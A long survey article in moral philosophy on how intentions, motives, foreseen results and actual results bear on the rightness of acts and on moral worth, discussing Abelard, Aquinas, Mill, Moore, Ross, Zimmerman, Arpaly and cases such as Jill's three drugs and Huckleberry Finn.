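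Bejczy also argued that, on Abelard's view, good intentions lose their merit if a person has the chance to act on them and doesn't. Abelard could easily accept this, because a man who still has his money and the land for a shelter but never builds it was probably not fully ready to build it, and so never had the intention.

The other criticism is harder to answer. Abelard thought that God's commandments are really about consent, so that "do not kill" means "do not consent to killing". This doesn't explain why God forbids consenting to a killing but not consenting to pick up a leaf. The obvious answer is that killing does something terrible to the person who dies. Abelard could say that it is simply God's will, but that makes the rule look arbitrary. He could also say that killing shows a lack of love for one's neighbour, but that is true only because of what killing does to the neighbour.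 Lillian King (2019), in *Abelard's Affective Intentionalism*, argued that for Abelard, charity, meaning love of God and neighbour, is what makes a person praiseworthy. That makes his view of good people more attractive, but a loving person still has to know which acts help or harm the neighbour.

### Aquinas's four kinds of goodness

Aquinas agreed with Abelard that a bad intention can make an act bad, but he denied that a good intention is enough to make an act good. In *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General* he distinguished four ways in which an act can be good.

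1. It is good simply as an action, because Aquinas thought that everything is good to the extent that it exists.
2. It is good because of its object, if it belongs to a good kind, such as using one's own property.
3. It is good because of its circumstances, if the time, place, amount and so on are right.
4. It is good because of its end, if the person does it for a good purpose.

Every act is good in the first way, even adultery, which can produce a child just as marriage can. That kind of goodness therefore never determines whether an act is good overall. An act is good without qualification only if it is good in all four ways, so a single defect makes it bad.

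A man who steals to give to the poor has a good end, but his act has a bad object and stays bad. A man who gives alms out of vanity has chosen a good kind of act and spoiled it with a bad end. Circumstances can also make an act bad. If a father, out of real pity, gives a beggar the money for his children's dinner, nothing is wrong with the object or the end, but he has given away money he couldn't spare.

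Abelard would not call the charitable thief good either. If the thief believes that stealing is wrong, he is at fault, and if he sincerely believes that God approves, he is blameless but mistaken. Aquinas's advantage is that he can explain the mistake. The thief is wrong because he is taking what belongs to somebody else, which counts against the act whatever he believes.

Aquinas and Abelard also differed about conscience. In the next question of the *Summa*, Aquinas agreed with Abelard that people do wrong if they act against their conscience, even when it is mistaken, and that a man who sleeps with another woman because he mistakes her for his wife has an excuse. But he thought that a man whose conscience tells him that adultery itself is allowed has no excuse, because he ought to know better. Aquinas would therefore condemn many of the persecutors whom Abelard called blameless.

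Aquinas's verdict that giving alms out of vanity is bad seems harsh, since the poor man is fed whatever the donor's motive. Aquinas could reply that the act is still good in some respects, though not without qualification. It is also unclear how to decide what the object of an act is. "Taking a loaf" sounds neutral and "taking someone else's loaf" sounds bad, but both can describe the same act. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas said that a person in desperate need who takes what they need from someone else is not really stealing. That seems right, but it shows that describing the object already involves much of the moral judgement.

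### What victims are owed

Deeds also seem to matter because of the people they affect. Suppose two burglars each set out to rob a flat. One steals a watch, while the other can't get the door open and goes home. Abelard would say that they are equally guilty. But the first burglar now has a duty to return the watch, and it is hard to see how a morally indifferent deed could give him that duty.

Abelard could reply that owing something is different from being guilty. If a girl accidentally kicks a ball through a neighbour's window, her family may owe the neighbour a new pane, though she has done nothing bad. Similarly, the first burglar has a debt that the second doesn't, without being a worse person. This is a good defence of Abelard's view of guilt, but it implies that deeds can create obligations whatever anyone intended, so they are not morally indifferent.

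Abelard's view of punishment also leaves little room for victims. He thought that only God can judge intentions, and that human courts punish mainly to deter people and set an example. In one of his cases, a poor woman accidentally smothers her baby while trying to keep it warm. He thought that she was not at fault, but that a court should punish her anyway so that other mothers would be more careful. Neither God's judgement of her intention nor the court's punishment addresses any wrong done to the baby.

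Abelard's ethics takes some account of victims, since he said that bad intentions show contempt for one's neighbour as well as for God. But both burglars showed the same contempt for the people they meant to rob, so anyone who accepts Abelard's view of guilt still needs something other than intention to explain why the first burglar should give the watch back.

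## Judging acts by results, by expected results, or by what the agent wills

A burglar who gets away with a watch owes his victim something that an unsuccessful burglar does not, because of what happened rather than what either of them intended. Consequentialists judge every act by its results. In the simplest version of their view, an act is right if no other act available to the person would have had better results, and otherwise it is wrong. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by the happiness in them. Consequentialists have never agreed about whether to ignore the agent's state of mind, although their view seems to imply that they should.

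### Mill and the drowning man

Mill thought that someone who saves a drowning man does what is morally right, whether from duty or in the hope of a reward. The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies objected that the motive surely matters sometimes. He imagined a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and who pulls the enemy out in order to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone should call this rescue morally right.

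Mill answered in a footnote that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive, because "the act itself is different". The tyrant's rescue is only the first step of something far worse than letting the man drown. Mill took an intention to be what the agent wills to do, and the tyrant wills a rescue followed by torture. A swimmer who wants a reward and one who acts from duty will the same rescue, so both do right. We may still think better of the dutiful swimmer, especially if his motive shows a lasting disposition likely to lead to other useful acts.

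This reply works well if the torture takes place. But suppose the enemy escapes in the harbour and lives to be eighty. The rescue then had excellent results and was the first step of an atrocity only in the tyrant's plans. If Mill would still have condemned it, he was judging the act by the results the tyrant willed instead of the results that followed.

Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, tried to explain why a utilitarian would give this role to intentions but not to motives, although both can affect results. Part of his explanation is about how to count actions. Mill had written elsewhere that an action consists of a volition and the effect that follows it, so people who will different things do different acts, even if their movements look the same. Ridge saw that this cannot be the whole explanation, because there is more than one reasonable way to count. Hume's *Treatise*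 can be counted as one book or as the three books Hume divided it into, and little depends on the choice. But it does matter whether we call an act wrong, so Mill needs a reason to count acts by their intentions and not by their motives.

Ridge found the reason in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill ties calling an act wrong to thinking that the person ought to be punished for it, if only by their own conscience. Ridge thought Mill would also have accepted Jeremy Bentham's argument against punishing people for harm regardless of fault. We tell someone that an act was wrong because we want them to feel guilty and not do it again, whereas we criticise their motives because we want them to feel ashamed and become a different sort of person. So on Ridge's reading, the tyrant can have acted wrongly even if his act turned out for the best, because he deserves punishment for what he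 set out to do.

This reading makes sense of the footnote, but it makes wrongness depend on whether punishment does any good. Ridge himself noted a weakness in Bentham's argument, since punishing blameless people might deter others or keep people away from risky activities. Jonathan Dancy discussed several other readings in *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (2000).

### Sidgwick on foreseen results

Mill's phrase "what the agent wills" leaves it unclear whether an agent wills the side effects they expect. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), proposed that in exact moral discussion "intention" should cover every result a person foresees as certain or probable, because nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen bad result by pleading that they did not desire it.

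By this rule, the gardener who mows early on a Sunday intends to wake the neighbour, and the hurried pharmacist intends the patient's death, though neither aims at these effects. Sidgwick's reason doesn't require such a wide sense of "intend", because we can hold the pharmacist responsible for a death she expected without saying she aimed at it. No definition of "intend" can settle whether aiming at a harm is ever worse than foreseeing it.

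Sidgwick agreed with Mill that judgements of right and wrong, strictly speaking, are about intentions and not motives. A man who commits perjury to save his father's life has a wrong intention and a good motive. Sidgwick also thought that a person's intention is not wholly right unless it includes holding back, as far as possible, any motive they know to be bad. He saw that this is often impossible. A prosecutor who has good grounds for charging a man she hates can resolve to see justice done, but if she also wants him to suffer, she cannot simply resolve to stop aiming at his suffering while she brings the charge.

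Under his rule, an intention includes everything the agent expects, so a utilitarian who judges acts by their intentions is mostly judging them by the agent's beliefs about their results.

### When only actual results count

In 1912, G. E. Moore removed the agent's beliefs from the test of rightness as well. Broad (1914) contrasted Moore, who made an act's rightness depend entirely on its actual results, with Bertrand Russell, who brought in its probable results. Broad thought Moore's theory simpler but, at first sight, much more paradoxical.

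On Moore's view, the waiter who clears away the poisoned glass does the right thing, unless he could have done something better. It doesn't matter that he only wanted to get home, and motives don't matter either. *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* gives the example of Jane and Anita, who each tell the police where a fugitive is hiding, Jane for revenge and Anita out of public spirit. If the results are the same and only results count, both act rightly or both act wrongly, though some people think that Jane acts wrongly and Anita rightly.

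The paradox is clearer in cases that end badly. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham describes a woman named Chen who can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. If actual results determine whether an act is wrong, it is wrong for her to flip the switch.

The usual defence, which Graham traced to Moore, is that Chen would act wrongly but deserve no blame. Graham pointed out that, given what she believes, Chen would be blameworthy if she refused to flip the switch, since she would be refusing to help Gomez for no reason. He argued that blameless wrongdoing is not strange. If you take my coat from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like yours, you have interfered with my property, but nobody should be indignant with you. The example supports Moore's side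 well because you clearly ought to give the coat back, whatever you intended.

People who aren't consequentialists can also tie duty to the facts. W. D. Ross, who thought we have duties such as keeping promises whether or not keeping them produces the most good, at first held that a man who promises to return a book does his duty if the book arrives, however carelessly he wrapped it. *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (Zimmerman, 2007) reports that Ross admitted this was curious but saw no objection in it, because he thought a careless success could be the right act and still be morally bad.

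### The doctor and the three drugs

Many philosophers reject this view mainly because of a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, building on one by Donald Regan. Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. A mild drug will relieve it without curing it. One of two strong drugs will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which.

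As Smith (2011) reports in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, Michael Zimmerman later assigned a value to each outcome: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for partial relief, 0 for no improvement and −100 for death. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For either strong drug, this is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

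| Option | Value if the first strong drug is the cure | Value if the second strong drug is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strong drug | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Second strong drug | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| Mild drug | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mild drug has the highest expected value, but giving whichever strong drug is the cure would be better. Jill therefore knows in advance that the mild drug is not the best choice, and she should obviously give it anyway. She can't justify this as doing what is most likely to be best, since each strong drug has an even chance of being best and the mild drug has none.

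With these values, Jill should switch to a strong drug only if she is more than about 93% sure it is the cure. This threshold is too low, because the values make John's death only twice as bad as his cure is good. If death counts as −10,000, she has to be about 99.9% sure. The choice of the mild drug does not depend on the exact numbers.

Zimmerman used the case to argue against the view that only the best act is right.

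1. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.
2. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give the mild drug.
3. Jill knows that one of the strong drugs would be better.
4. If only the best act were right, a conscientious Jill would be deliberately doing what she believes to be wrong.
5. So it is not true that only the best act is right.

The argument depends on Jill knowing that the mild drug isn't best. If her only options were no drug and an unfamiliar drug that might cure or kill, a follower of Moore could say that a cautious Jill doesn't know which choice is right. She would not be choosing something she believes to be wrong.

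### Whether duty follows beliefs, evidence or facts

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard had already argued against Moore's kind of view in a 1932 lecture, reprinted in his *Moral Writings* (2002). He imagined a driver about to turn from a side road onto a main road. If the facts determine her duty, she has a duty to slow down only if traffic is coming. If the road turns out to be empty, she ought to conclude that she was mistaken in thinking she had to slow down, but nobody thinks about precautions this way. He added that if duty depended on actual results, nobody could ever know that they had a particular duty, because nobody knows for certain what an act will bring about.

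He concluded that a person's duty depends on what they think is likely. He also thought that a duty is strictly a duty to set oneself to do something, such as shout to revive a man who has fainted, and never a duty to do it. Someone who has become paralysed without knowing it can try to shout for help just as another person can, and trying is all that is up to either of them.

The lecture changed Ross's mind. In *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939), he no longer thought that a man who posts a book carelessly has done his duty if the Post Office's vigilance gets it there. He also made duty depend on the person's moral beliefs, not only their beliefs about the facts. He thought that someone who is mistaken about morality has a duty to do what they believe to be right, although they should be ashamed of the mistake and try to correct it.

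The view that our beliefs settle our duties is difficult to accept. Zimmerman objected that it would mean we can hardly be wrong about our duties and have no reason to investigate when in doubt. Any act, however vile, would be right if the person thought it best. He also rejected Prichard's argument that we have duties only to try, because only our efforts are completely within our control. Nobody completely controls even their own efforts, since we had to be born before we could make any. If partial control is enough for a duty to try to return a book, it is enough for a duty to return it.

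In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman changed Jill's case so that one drug would in fact be best, she believes that another would be, and her evidence favours the third. If she asks an adviser which drug she ought to give, it does not help to hear that she ought to give one objectively, another subjectively and the third in light of the evidence. She wants to know which one to give, and Zimmerman's own answer was the one her evidence favours. More exactly, he thought that people ought to choose the option with the best prospects, which in simple cases means the highest expected value.

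The pharmacist cases show how the three views differ. The pharmacist who doesn't check the label believes she is handing over the right medicine, so on Ross's later view she does what she ought to do. On Zimmerman's view she acts wrongly, because checking would have taken only a few seconds and given the patient better prospects. The pharmacist with the falsified label acts rightly on both these views and wrongly on Moore's.

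Smith replied to Zimmerman with a case like Jill's, but one that creates a problem for the evidence view. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. Each option might cure her, but doing nothing might leave her without the use of a foot, and the treatments might leave her without the use of her left or right hand. The worst possible totals are −30 for doing nothing and −110 and −160 for the treatments. Harry does not know how likely any of these outcomes is. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. On Smith's figures the colleague is right, since doing nothing has an expected value of −24 and the first treatment has one of 7, but the colleague does not share these figures with Harry. A conscientious Harry would still leave the tremor untreated, because he knows too little to risk the patient's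 hands.

Harry therefore deliberately does what is wrong on Zimmerman's view, just as Jill does on Moore's. Smith concluded that the argument from the conscientious person would count against any standard, because someone can always have too little information to apply it. She did not conclude that everyone should avoid the worst possible outcome.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman responded by making duty depend only on evidence the person has used, which in practice means the justified beliefs they actually hold. This deals with Harry, who has not worked out the probabilities. But it also means that someone who borrows a book and forgets about it may no longer have a duty to return it. Similarly, the father who forgot to collect his daughter might have had no duty to collect her while he forgot, which is surely wrong. Zimmerman's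 revision also implies that thinking harder about a decision changes what we ought to do, while most people would say that it helps us find out what we ought to do. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, agreed that duty depends on what a person is in a position to know but rejected Zimmerman's version of this view.

Graham defended the view that the facts determine whether an act is right, though with reservations. He thought that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong, because some wrongs are much worse than others. Giving John the mild drug is a small wrong that avoids the risk of killing him. Graham thought that when we say Jill "ought" to give it, we mean only that it is the sensible way to pursue her goals. The devil uses the word in the same way when he decides that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake, because the plague will cause more suffering.

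Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, objected that Jill ought to give the mild drug even if she doesn't care about John at all. Graham later allowed for this by saying that the "ought" depends on the goals Jill ideally should have. Smith replied that those are moral goals, so the "ought" is a moral one. This seems right. Graham's account works for the devil because we are only asking what serves the devil's purposes, but when we advise a doctor we are not just asking what serves hers.

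Hardly anyone thinks that Jill should gamble with John's life. The main disagreement is whether giving the mild drug is right, or wrong but still what she should do. Mason noted that both ways of talking are natural. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which strong drug is the cure, she may say that the right thing would have been to prescribe it, while John says that she did the right thing by playing safe. Mason still argued that we should call the safe choice "right", because morality requires people to take uncertainty into account. That use is better when someone is deciding what to do, though the facts still matter afterwards, such as when someone has to give back a coat.

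### Beliefs without aims

None of this makes Jill's aim relevant. Suppose another doctor, with the same evidence, gives the mild drug because a patient who is only partly cured will keep coming back and paying. On Zimmerman's view she does the right thing, as Jill does, since the drug has the same prospects whoever prescribes it. So a person's beliefs may help settle whether an act is right even if their intentions do not. The waiter did right judged by the facts, but something slightly wrong judged by his evidence, because he took away a drink that a customer hadn't finished. His wish to get home makes no difference to either verdict.

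Prichard and the later Ross are an exception. If a duty is always a duty to set oneself to bring something about, the waiter did not accidentally do his duty to the diner, because he never tried to help her. Ross thought it "almost true" that intentions make actions right or wrong, and hesitated only because people can have intentions they never act on. He agreed with Mill that motives do not make actions right or wrong. A man who sets himself to pay a debt does what he ought, whether he acts from duty, from fear of a lawsuit, or from a wish to harm his creditor by giving him more money than is good for him.

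Even a strict consequentialist may have to take some account of intentions. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, pointed out that many consequentialists think acting with a bad intention makes the world slightly worse, even when everything else stays the same. If so, they have to count the intention when they evaluate an act. Suppose the greedy doctor's prescription would be worth 40 points with a good intention, and her bad intention reduces that to 39. Since consequentialists require people to do the best they can, she ought not to act with the bad intention.

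This argument assumes that the greedy doctor could have given the drug without the bad intention. Sidgwick's point about the prosecutor is a reason to doubt that. If the doctor wants the extra fees and knows that the prescription will bring them in, she may not be able to stop aiming at them just by deciding to. In that case the best she can do is worth 39, and she should still prescribe the drug, because leaving John untreated is worth nothing.

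## Doing the right thing and deserving credit for it

The greedy doctor gives John the right drug, but few people would admire her for it. In 1785, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the similar example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does what duty requires but earns no credit for it, because his honesty has no moral worth. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow, 2019) quotes Kant's explanation that unless people act for the sake of the moral law, any match between their conduct and the law is "only very contingent and precarious", because the same motive will often lead them to do wrong. The shopkeeper, for example, would presumably cheat if cheating became more profitable.

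On a stricter view, the shopkeeper has not even done his duty, because his duty was to be honest for the right reason. Acting rightly would then always require a good motive. W. D. Ross argued against this view at length.

### Why Ross thought that duty never includes a motive

Ross thought that we have duties to do things but never duties to do them from a particular motive. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, though, he admitted that it is natural to say a man who repays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit has not done what he ought.

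Ross's main reason for excluding motive from duty was that nobody can choose a motive. For Ross, having a motive means thinking that an act would have a certain character and wanting to do an act of that character. To repay a debt out of kindness, a debtor would have to believe that repayment would do his creditor good, and want to do him good. He can't produce that belief or desire on the spot, though he may be able to cultivate them over time. But his duty applies now, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't. So the debtor's duty can only be to hand over the money.

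In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary on Ross's 1930 version of the argument, Crisp pointed out that some people already have the good motive. Suppose the debtor is fond of his creditor and also afraid of the lawsuit. Perhaps he ought to repay the money out of fondness. Ross considered this possibility in 1939 and answered that the debtor cannot have a duty to be under the influence of fondness, because he already is. This answer is not enough, since the question is which of his two motives he should act on. Ross also needs the claim that someone with two motives for doing the same thing cannot decide which of them will move him. This seems true, and Sidgwick's prosecutor faces the same difficulty when she wants justice and also wants the defendant to suffer.

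Crisp also questioned the principle that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. If a man promises to give a speech and then gets too drunk to speak, we are inclined to blame him for not giving the speech as well as for drinking. The debtor might be in a similar position if he has nursed a grudge against his creditor for so long that he can no longer feel any kindness towards him. Ross could reply that the debtor went wrong during the years he nursed the grudge. Ross thought that building a good character is one of our main duties, and this debtor neglected it.

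### A duty to act from duty

Ross had a separate argument about the sense of duty, which he considered the best motive of all. Suppose someone says that the debtor has a duty to repay the money from a sense of duty. To do that, he must repay it from the thought "It is my duty to repay the money." But on this theory that thought is false, because his duty is to repay the money from a sense of duty, not simply to repay it. We can correct the thought to "It is my duty to repay the money from the thought that it is my duty to repay the money", but this still ends with a plain duty to repay the money, and so will every further correction. Ross concluded that anyone who tells the debtor that he has a duty to act from duty is asking him to act on a thought that they must themselves consider false.

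Crisp doubted that there is a contradiction here. "He has a duty to repay the money from a sense of duty" conflicts with "He has a duty to repay the money" only if each sentence fully describes his duty, and a follower of Kant can say that only the longer one does. If a university requires students to hand in a signed form, a student who thinks "I must hand in the form" has left out the signature, but her thought is true. Crisp also noted that many moral theories separate what people ought to do from what they should think about while doing it. Someone might hold that we ought to help others out of concern for them, but shouldn't think about this duty while helping. Crisp seems right, because although the debtor's thought is always incomplete, Ross has not shown that it is false.

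The philosopher L. A. Reid also defended a duty to act from duty. He thought everyone has a capacity to recognise duties and want to fulfil them, and that we have a duty to use this capacity when we act. This duty is about a state of mind, unlike a duty to repay money, which is about an action. The capacity has no content until it has a particular duty to work on, so the two duties are on different levels, and Reid saw no regress between them.

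Ross did not think that this answered his argument, but he left his readers to judge. He also asked when anybody would face the choice that Reid described. Suppose that the debtor is moved not by the sense of duty but by admiration for a friend who has urged him to act from duty. He might wish that the sense of duty moved him instead, but he can't bring that about by choosing it. If the sense of duty already moves him, he has no need to choose it. He is deciding what to do, and he takes for granted that his motive will last until he has done it.

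This is a good answer to Reid, but it depends on the claim that people cannot choose their motives, not on the regress. Walschots (2022), in *Kant and the Duty to Act from Duty*, came to a similar conclusion about Kant. Ross had named Kant as the great example of a philosopher who believes in a duty to act from duty, and several Kant scholars have read Kant the same way. They worried about a different regress, in which every duty brings a further duty to do it from duty, and so on, so that nobody could ever fulfil them all.

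Walschots argued that Kant rejected any duty to act from duty. Kant called a duty to love an absurdity, because love is a feeling and nobody can feel it at will. He said the same about respect, which for him is the feeling that moves people who act from duty. He did think that we have a duty to strive to become people for whom the thought of duty is enough motivation, and that practice helps, since people who do good to others come to love them. By 1939 Ross also read Kant as holding that an action's motive determines its moral worth, not whether it is right.

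### How people work out what to do

Ross's two other arguments were about deliberation. Suppose the debtor has £500 and is unsure whether he ought to repay his creditor or give the money to his sister, who can't pay her rent. If he is asking seriously, he intends to do whatever turns out to be his duty, because it is his duty. He will therefore act from the same motive whichever way he decides. Ross inferred that the motive cannot make one of these acts his duty rather than the other.

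Ross added that people trying to work out their duty don't in fact think about the motives they would act from. The debtor thinks about what he promised and how badly his sister and his creditor need the money. Ross agreed that it is sensible to examine one's motives while deliberating, because a man who wants to keep the money for himself can easily persuade himself that he is entitled to it, but finding out that he wants to keep it does not tell him whether he ought to.

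These arguments show that thinking about motives does not help us choose between acts. They don't quite show that duty never includes a motive, because a requirement can apply equally to every option. A poetry competition's rule that entries must be typed does not help a poet decide which poem to send, but she still has to type it. To rule out a similar requirement for motives, Ross has to rely again on the claim that nobody can choose their motives.

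The creditor's position also supports Ross. Once the debtor has paid him, the creditor can't reasonably say that he is still owed a payment made from a better motive. But Ross did not think that a debtor who pays from selfish motives deserves any credit. He said that such a person does his duty "as it were by accident", and that his action is morally worthless. Ross also held that a man who paid his debts and told the truth all his life out of pure selfishness would have failed in one of his most important duties, which is to cultivate a sense of duty. This was his reply to the possible objection that, on his view, such a man would have done everything that morality asks.

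Ross therefore judged acts separately from motives, much as Mill had. Judith Jarvis Thomson later made a similar distinction between acts and agents in her work on intention. Ross even thought that a person could deserve moral approval for doing a wrong act from a good motive, whereas most recent writers attribute moral worth only to right acts.

### Which motives earn credit

Almost everyone who writes about moral worth, including people who disagree about what makes acts right, agrees that praise for a right act should depend on its motive. Arpaly (2002) pointed out in *Moral Worth* that utilitarians can value two equal donations to Oxfam equally, because they do the same good, and still think better of a donor who gives from compassion than of one who gives on her accountant's advice.

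Philosophers disagree about which motive earns a person credit for a right act. Tal and Tierney (2023) describe two camps in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*. On what we can call the rightness view, a person earns credit if they do the act because it is right. This view is usually attributed to Kant, and its recent defenders include Barbara Herman, Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King. On the features view, which Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have defended, a person earns credit if they do the act because of the features that make it right, for example because it keeps a promise or spares somebody pain.

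Tal and Tierney's example is a professor who gives her students extra time for their assignments during a pandemic. If she does it to get good student evaluations, she deserves no credit on either view. If she does it because she cares about her students' well-being, but thinks it is wrong because she mistakenly believes that she must never break university policy, she deserves credit on the features view but not on the rightness view. If she is unmoved by their well-being and does it only because she knows it is right, the verdicts are reversed.

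### Doing right by accident

Both camps agree that nobody earns credit for doing the right thing by accident. The waiter who cleared away the poisoned glass is an easy case, because he did not know that he was saving anyone. The shopkeeper is a harder case, because he charges a fair price on purpose. He still does the right thing by accident, because his reason, profit, has nothing to do with why fair prices are right. Arpaly argued that he would deserve no credit even if the pursuit of profit always led people to act rightly. She compared him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

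A good motive is not enough to earn credit for doing the right thing either. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, described a woman, Dora, who goes to a concert because she believes the proceeds will go to charity. They won't, but going is still the right thing to do because she promised a friend she would be there, which she has forgotten. Dora may deserve credit for her generosity, but not for keeping her promise.

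Each camp thinks that the other gives credit for actions that are right only by accident. Herman imagined someone who, out of kindness, helps a stranger carry a heavy painting, and the stranger turns out to be an art thief. If the stranger had been an artist, helping would have been right, but only by luck, since the same kindness would have led the helper to assist a thief. In Sliwa's example, Jean drives a friend to an important meeting to save the friend from embarrassment. Sliwa asked what Jean would have done if the only way to prevent the embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend.

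Isserow replied that a person can want to help a friend without being willing to do whatever it takes. She also thought that the credit people deserve for an act does not usually depend on what they would have done in other situations. If a woman dives into dangerous rapids to rescue her poodle, it would be silly to deny her credit because she would not have gone in after a Great Dane. But it does seem to matter if she would not have gone in without an audience. Isserow explained that we can infer from her need for an audience that she was trying to win admiration, but we can't infer a motive like that from her unwillingness to rescue a larger dog.

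Herman's and Sliwa's examples are therefore not very damaging to the features view. *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* (Cunningham 2021) gives a harder case. Lucy takes her children to school because she promised her partner that she would, although it means missing an unimportant work meeting. Keeping the promise is right, but Lucy thinks that even a minor meeting outweighs a promise to her family unless keeping the promise would also make her happy, as it will this morning. Cunningham thought that she deserves no credit. That may be too harsh, but Isserow's point about the audience supports giving her less than full credit, because it is a fact about Lucy's actual motives that her promise moves her only because keeping it will be pleasant.

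Singh described a surgeon, Jack, who saves a stranger from a snake bite because he is interested in saving lives, though he sees nothing morally important about it. Singh compared him with another surgeon who does the same thing out of a fascination with draining venom, and thought that neither deserves credit for acting rightly. Whether Jack deserves credit depends on what his interest is like. If he likes saving lives the way some people like completing a set of stamps, he doesn't care about the stranger. If he wants her to live for her own sake, it is hard to see why he should also have to think about morality to deserve it.

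The rightness view also faces cases in which someone does the right thing by accident. Arpaly imagined an extremist called Ron who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do the right thing. Sparing her is right, but it is an accident that his moral beliefs protect her. In Singh's milder example, Simon thinks that morality consists of helping one's friends and harming one's enemies, and he helps a friend move house because it is right.

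Sliwa's version of the rightness view excludes people like Ron, because it requires a person to know that the act is right, not merely believe it. Isserow objected that this is too strict. In her example, John sees a child drowning and ought to save her, but is unsure whether risking his life would violate his duties to himself. He thinks it slightly more likely that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and brings her back. John does not know that he is doing the right thing, but refusing him credit seems wrong. Johnson King's version requires only that the person deliberately does the right thing. Singh agreed that a person who deliberately does right does not do so by accident, but thought that this does not settle which motives make an act deliberately right.

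### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Everyone around Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he never thinks to doubt it. He resolves to turn Jim in because he believes it is the right thing to do, but when the chance comes, he can't. He concludes that he is weak and may as well give up on being good.

Whether Huck deserves credit depends partly on why he doesn't turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw him as a soft-hearted boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly thought that if this were Huck's only motive, he would be doing something good by accident. But Arpaly preferred a different reading, in which Huck's time with Jim leads him to see Jim as a person much like himself, though he never puts this into words. At one point he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He is reluctant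 to turn Jim in because Jim is a person, which is also what would make it wrong. On this reading Huck is a good boy who doesn't know much about morality. Arpaly compared him to a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates.

Huck therefore earns credit for helping Jim on the features view, but not on the rightness view, since he believes he is doing wrong. Abelard and Aquinas would have judged him more harshly, since both condemned acting against one's conscience even when it is mistaken. The features view still requires Huck to intend to protect Jim, since he would deserve no credit for hiding him by mistake, but it doesn't require him to intend to do anything moral.

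Arpaly added that the amount of credit depends on how deeply the person cares. The Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had attacks of compassion for the victims of his regime, which he regarded as weakness and usually overcame easily. Arpaly imagined that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, Arpaly did not find this praiseworthy. Arpaly also described a woman who gives to charity because someone happened to telephone on a Sunday morning when her credit card was near the bed. She may give for a good reason, but she cares so little that she should not expect much praise.

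Singh thought both camps had misunderstood Huck. If Huck cared about Jim's being a person without seeing any moral importance in it, he would do right only by accident. But if someone can recognise that Jim is a person without noticing that he has done so, he can also recognise, without noticing, that this is a moral reason to help Jim. Singh suggested that readers assume Huck recognises this reason without noticing, and admire him for it.

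This account of Huck is believable, but it makes the requirement of a moral judgement very easy to meet. Huck sincerely says that he is doing wrong. If he can still count as judging, deep down, that he is doing right, it is hard to say what could show that a person had helped someone without making a moral judgement.

### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

Michael Smith attacked the rightness view on other grounds in 1994. He thought that good people care directly about things such as honesty, justice, and their children and friends. In his view, people who care only about doing what they believe to be right, whatever that may be, have "a fetish or moral vice". If a mother sits up all night with her feverish son and explains that she always wants to do the right thing and has worked out that this is it, most people will feel that something is missing.

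Arpaly's example comes from Flaubert. After an unhappy affair and a long illness, Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but she loses interest in orphans when her next lover arrives. She wants to be good, and there is nothing wrong with what she does. Arpaly thought Madame Bovary was in love with the romance of morality.

These examples are less of a problem for the rightness view than they seem, because in each of them something else is wrong. Madame Bovary's concern for morality is shallow. The mother seems cold because she mentions only her concern to do right, and she would seem quite different if she also loved her son. Singh agreed with Smith that it is odd to care only about whether acts are right and not about why, but saw nothing odd in caring about both. On a night when she is too tired to feel much love, the mother may be glad that she also cares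 about doing right.

The features view may face the same charge. A talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's July 2026 conference argued that wanting to do an act only because it has the feature that makes it right is just as much of a fetish. It is only a conference talk, but its point is easy to illustrate. Suppose the mother sits up with her son only because it reduces suffering, and he just happens to be the one suffering. She is acting for a feature that makes her act right, yet she still seems to be missing something. If so, Smith's objection gives us no reason to prefer the features view.

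### Accepting both motives

Several philosophers have tried to accommodate both motives. Isserow thought that either is enough, provided the person also acts competently. Her example of incompetence is Cara, who has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief and flips a coin to decide. The coin lands on "yes", and she gives because she wants to do her duty. Cara is right to give and has a good motive, but she has no insight into why giving is right. Isserow therefore required that people have good grounds for believing they ought to do what they do. John meets this condition, even though he is not sure he should save the child. It is less clear that Huck meets it, because he believes he ought to turn Jim in.

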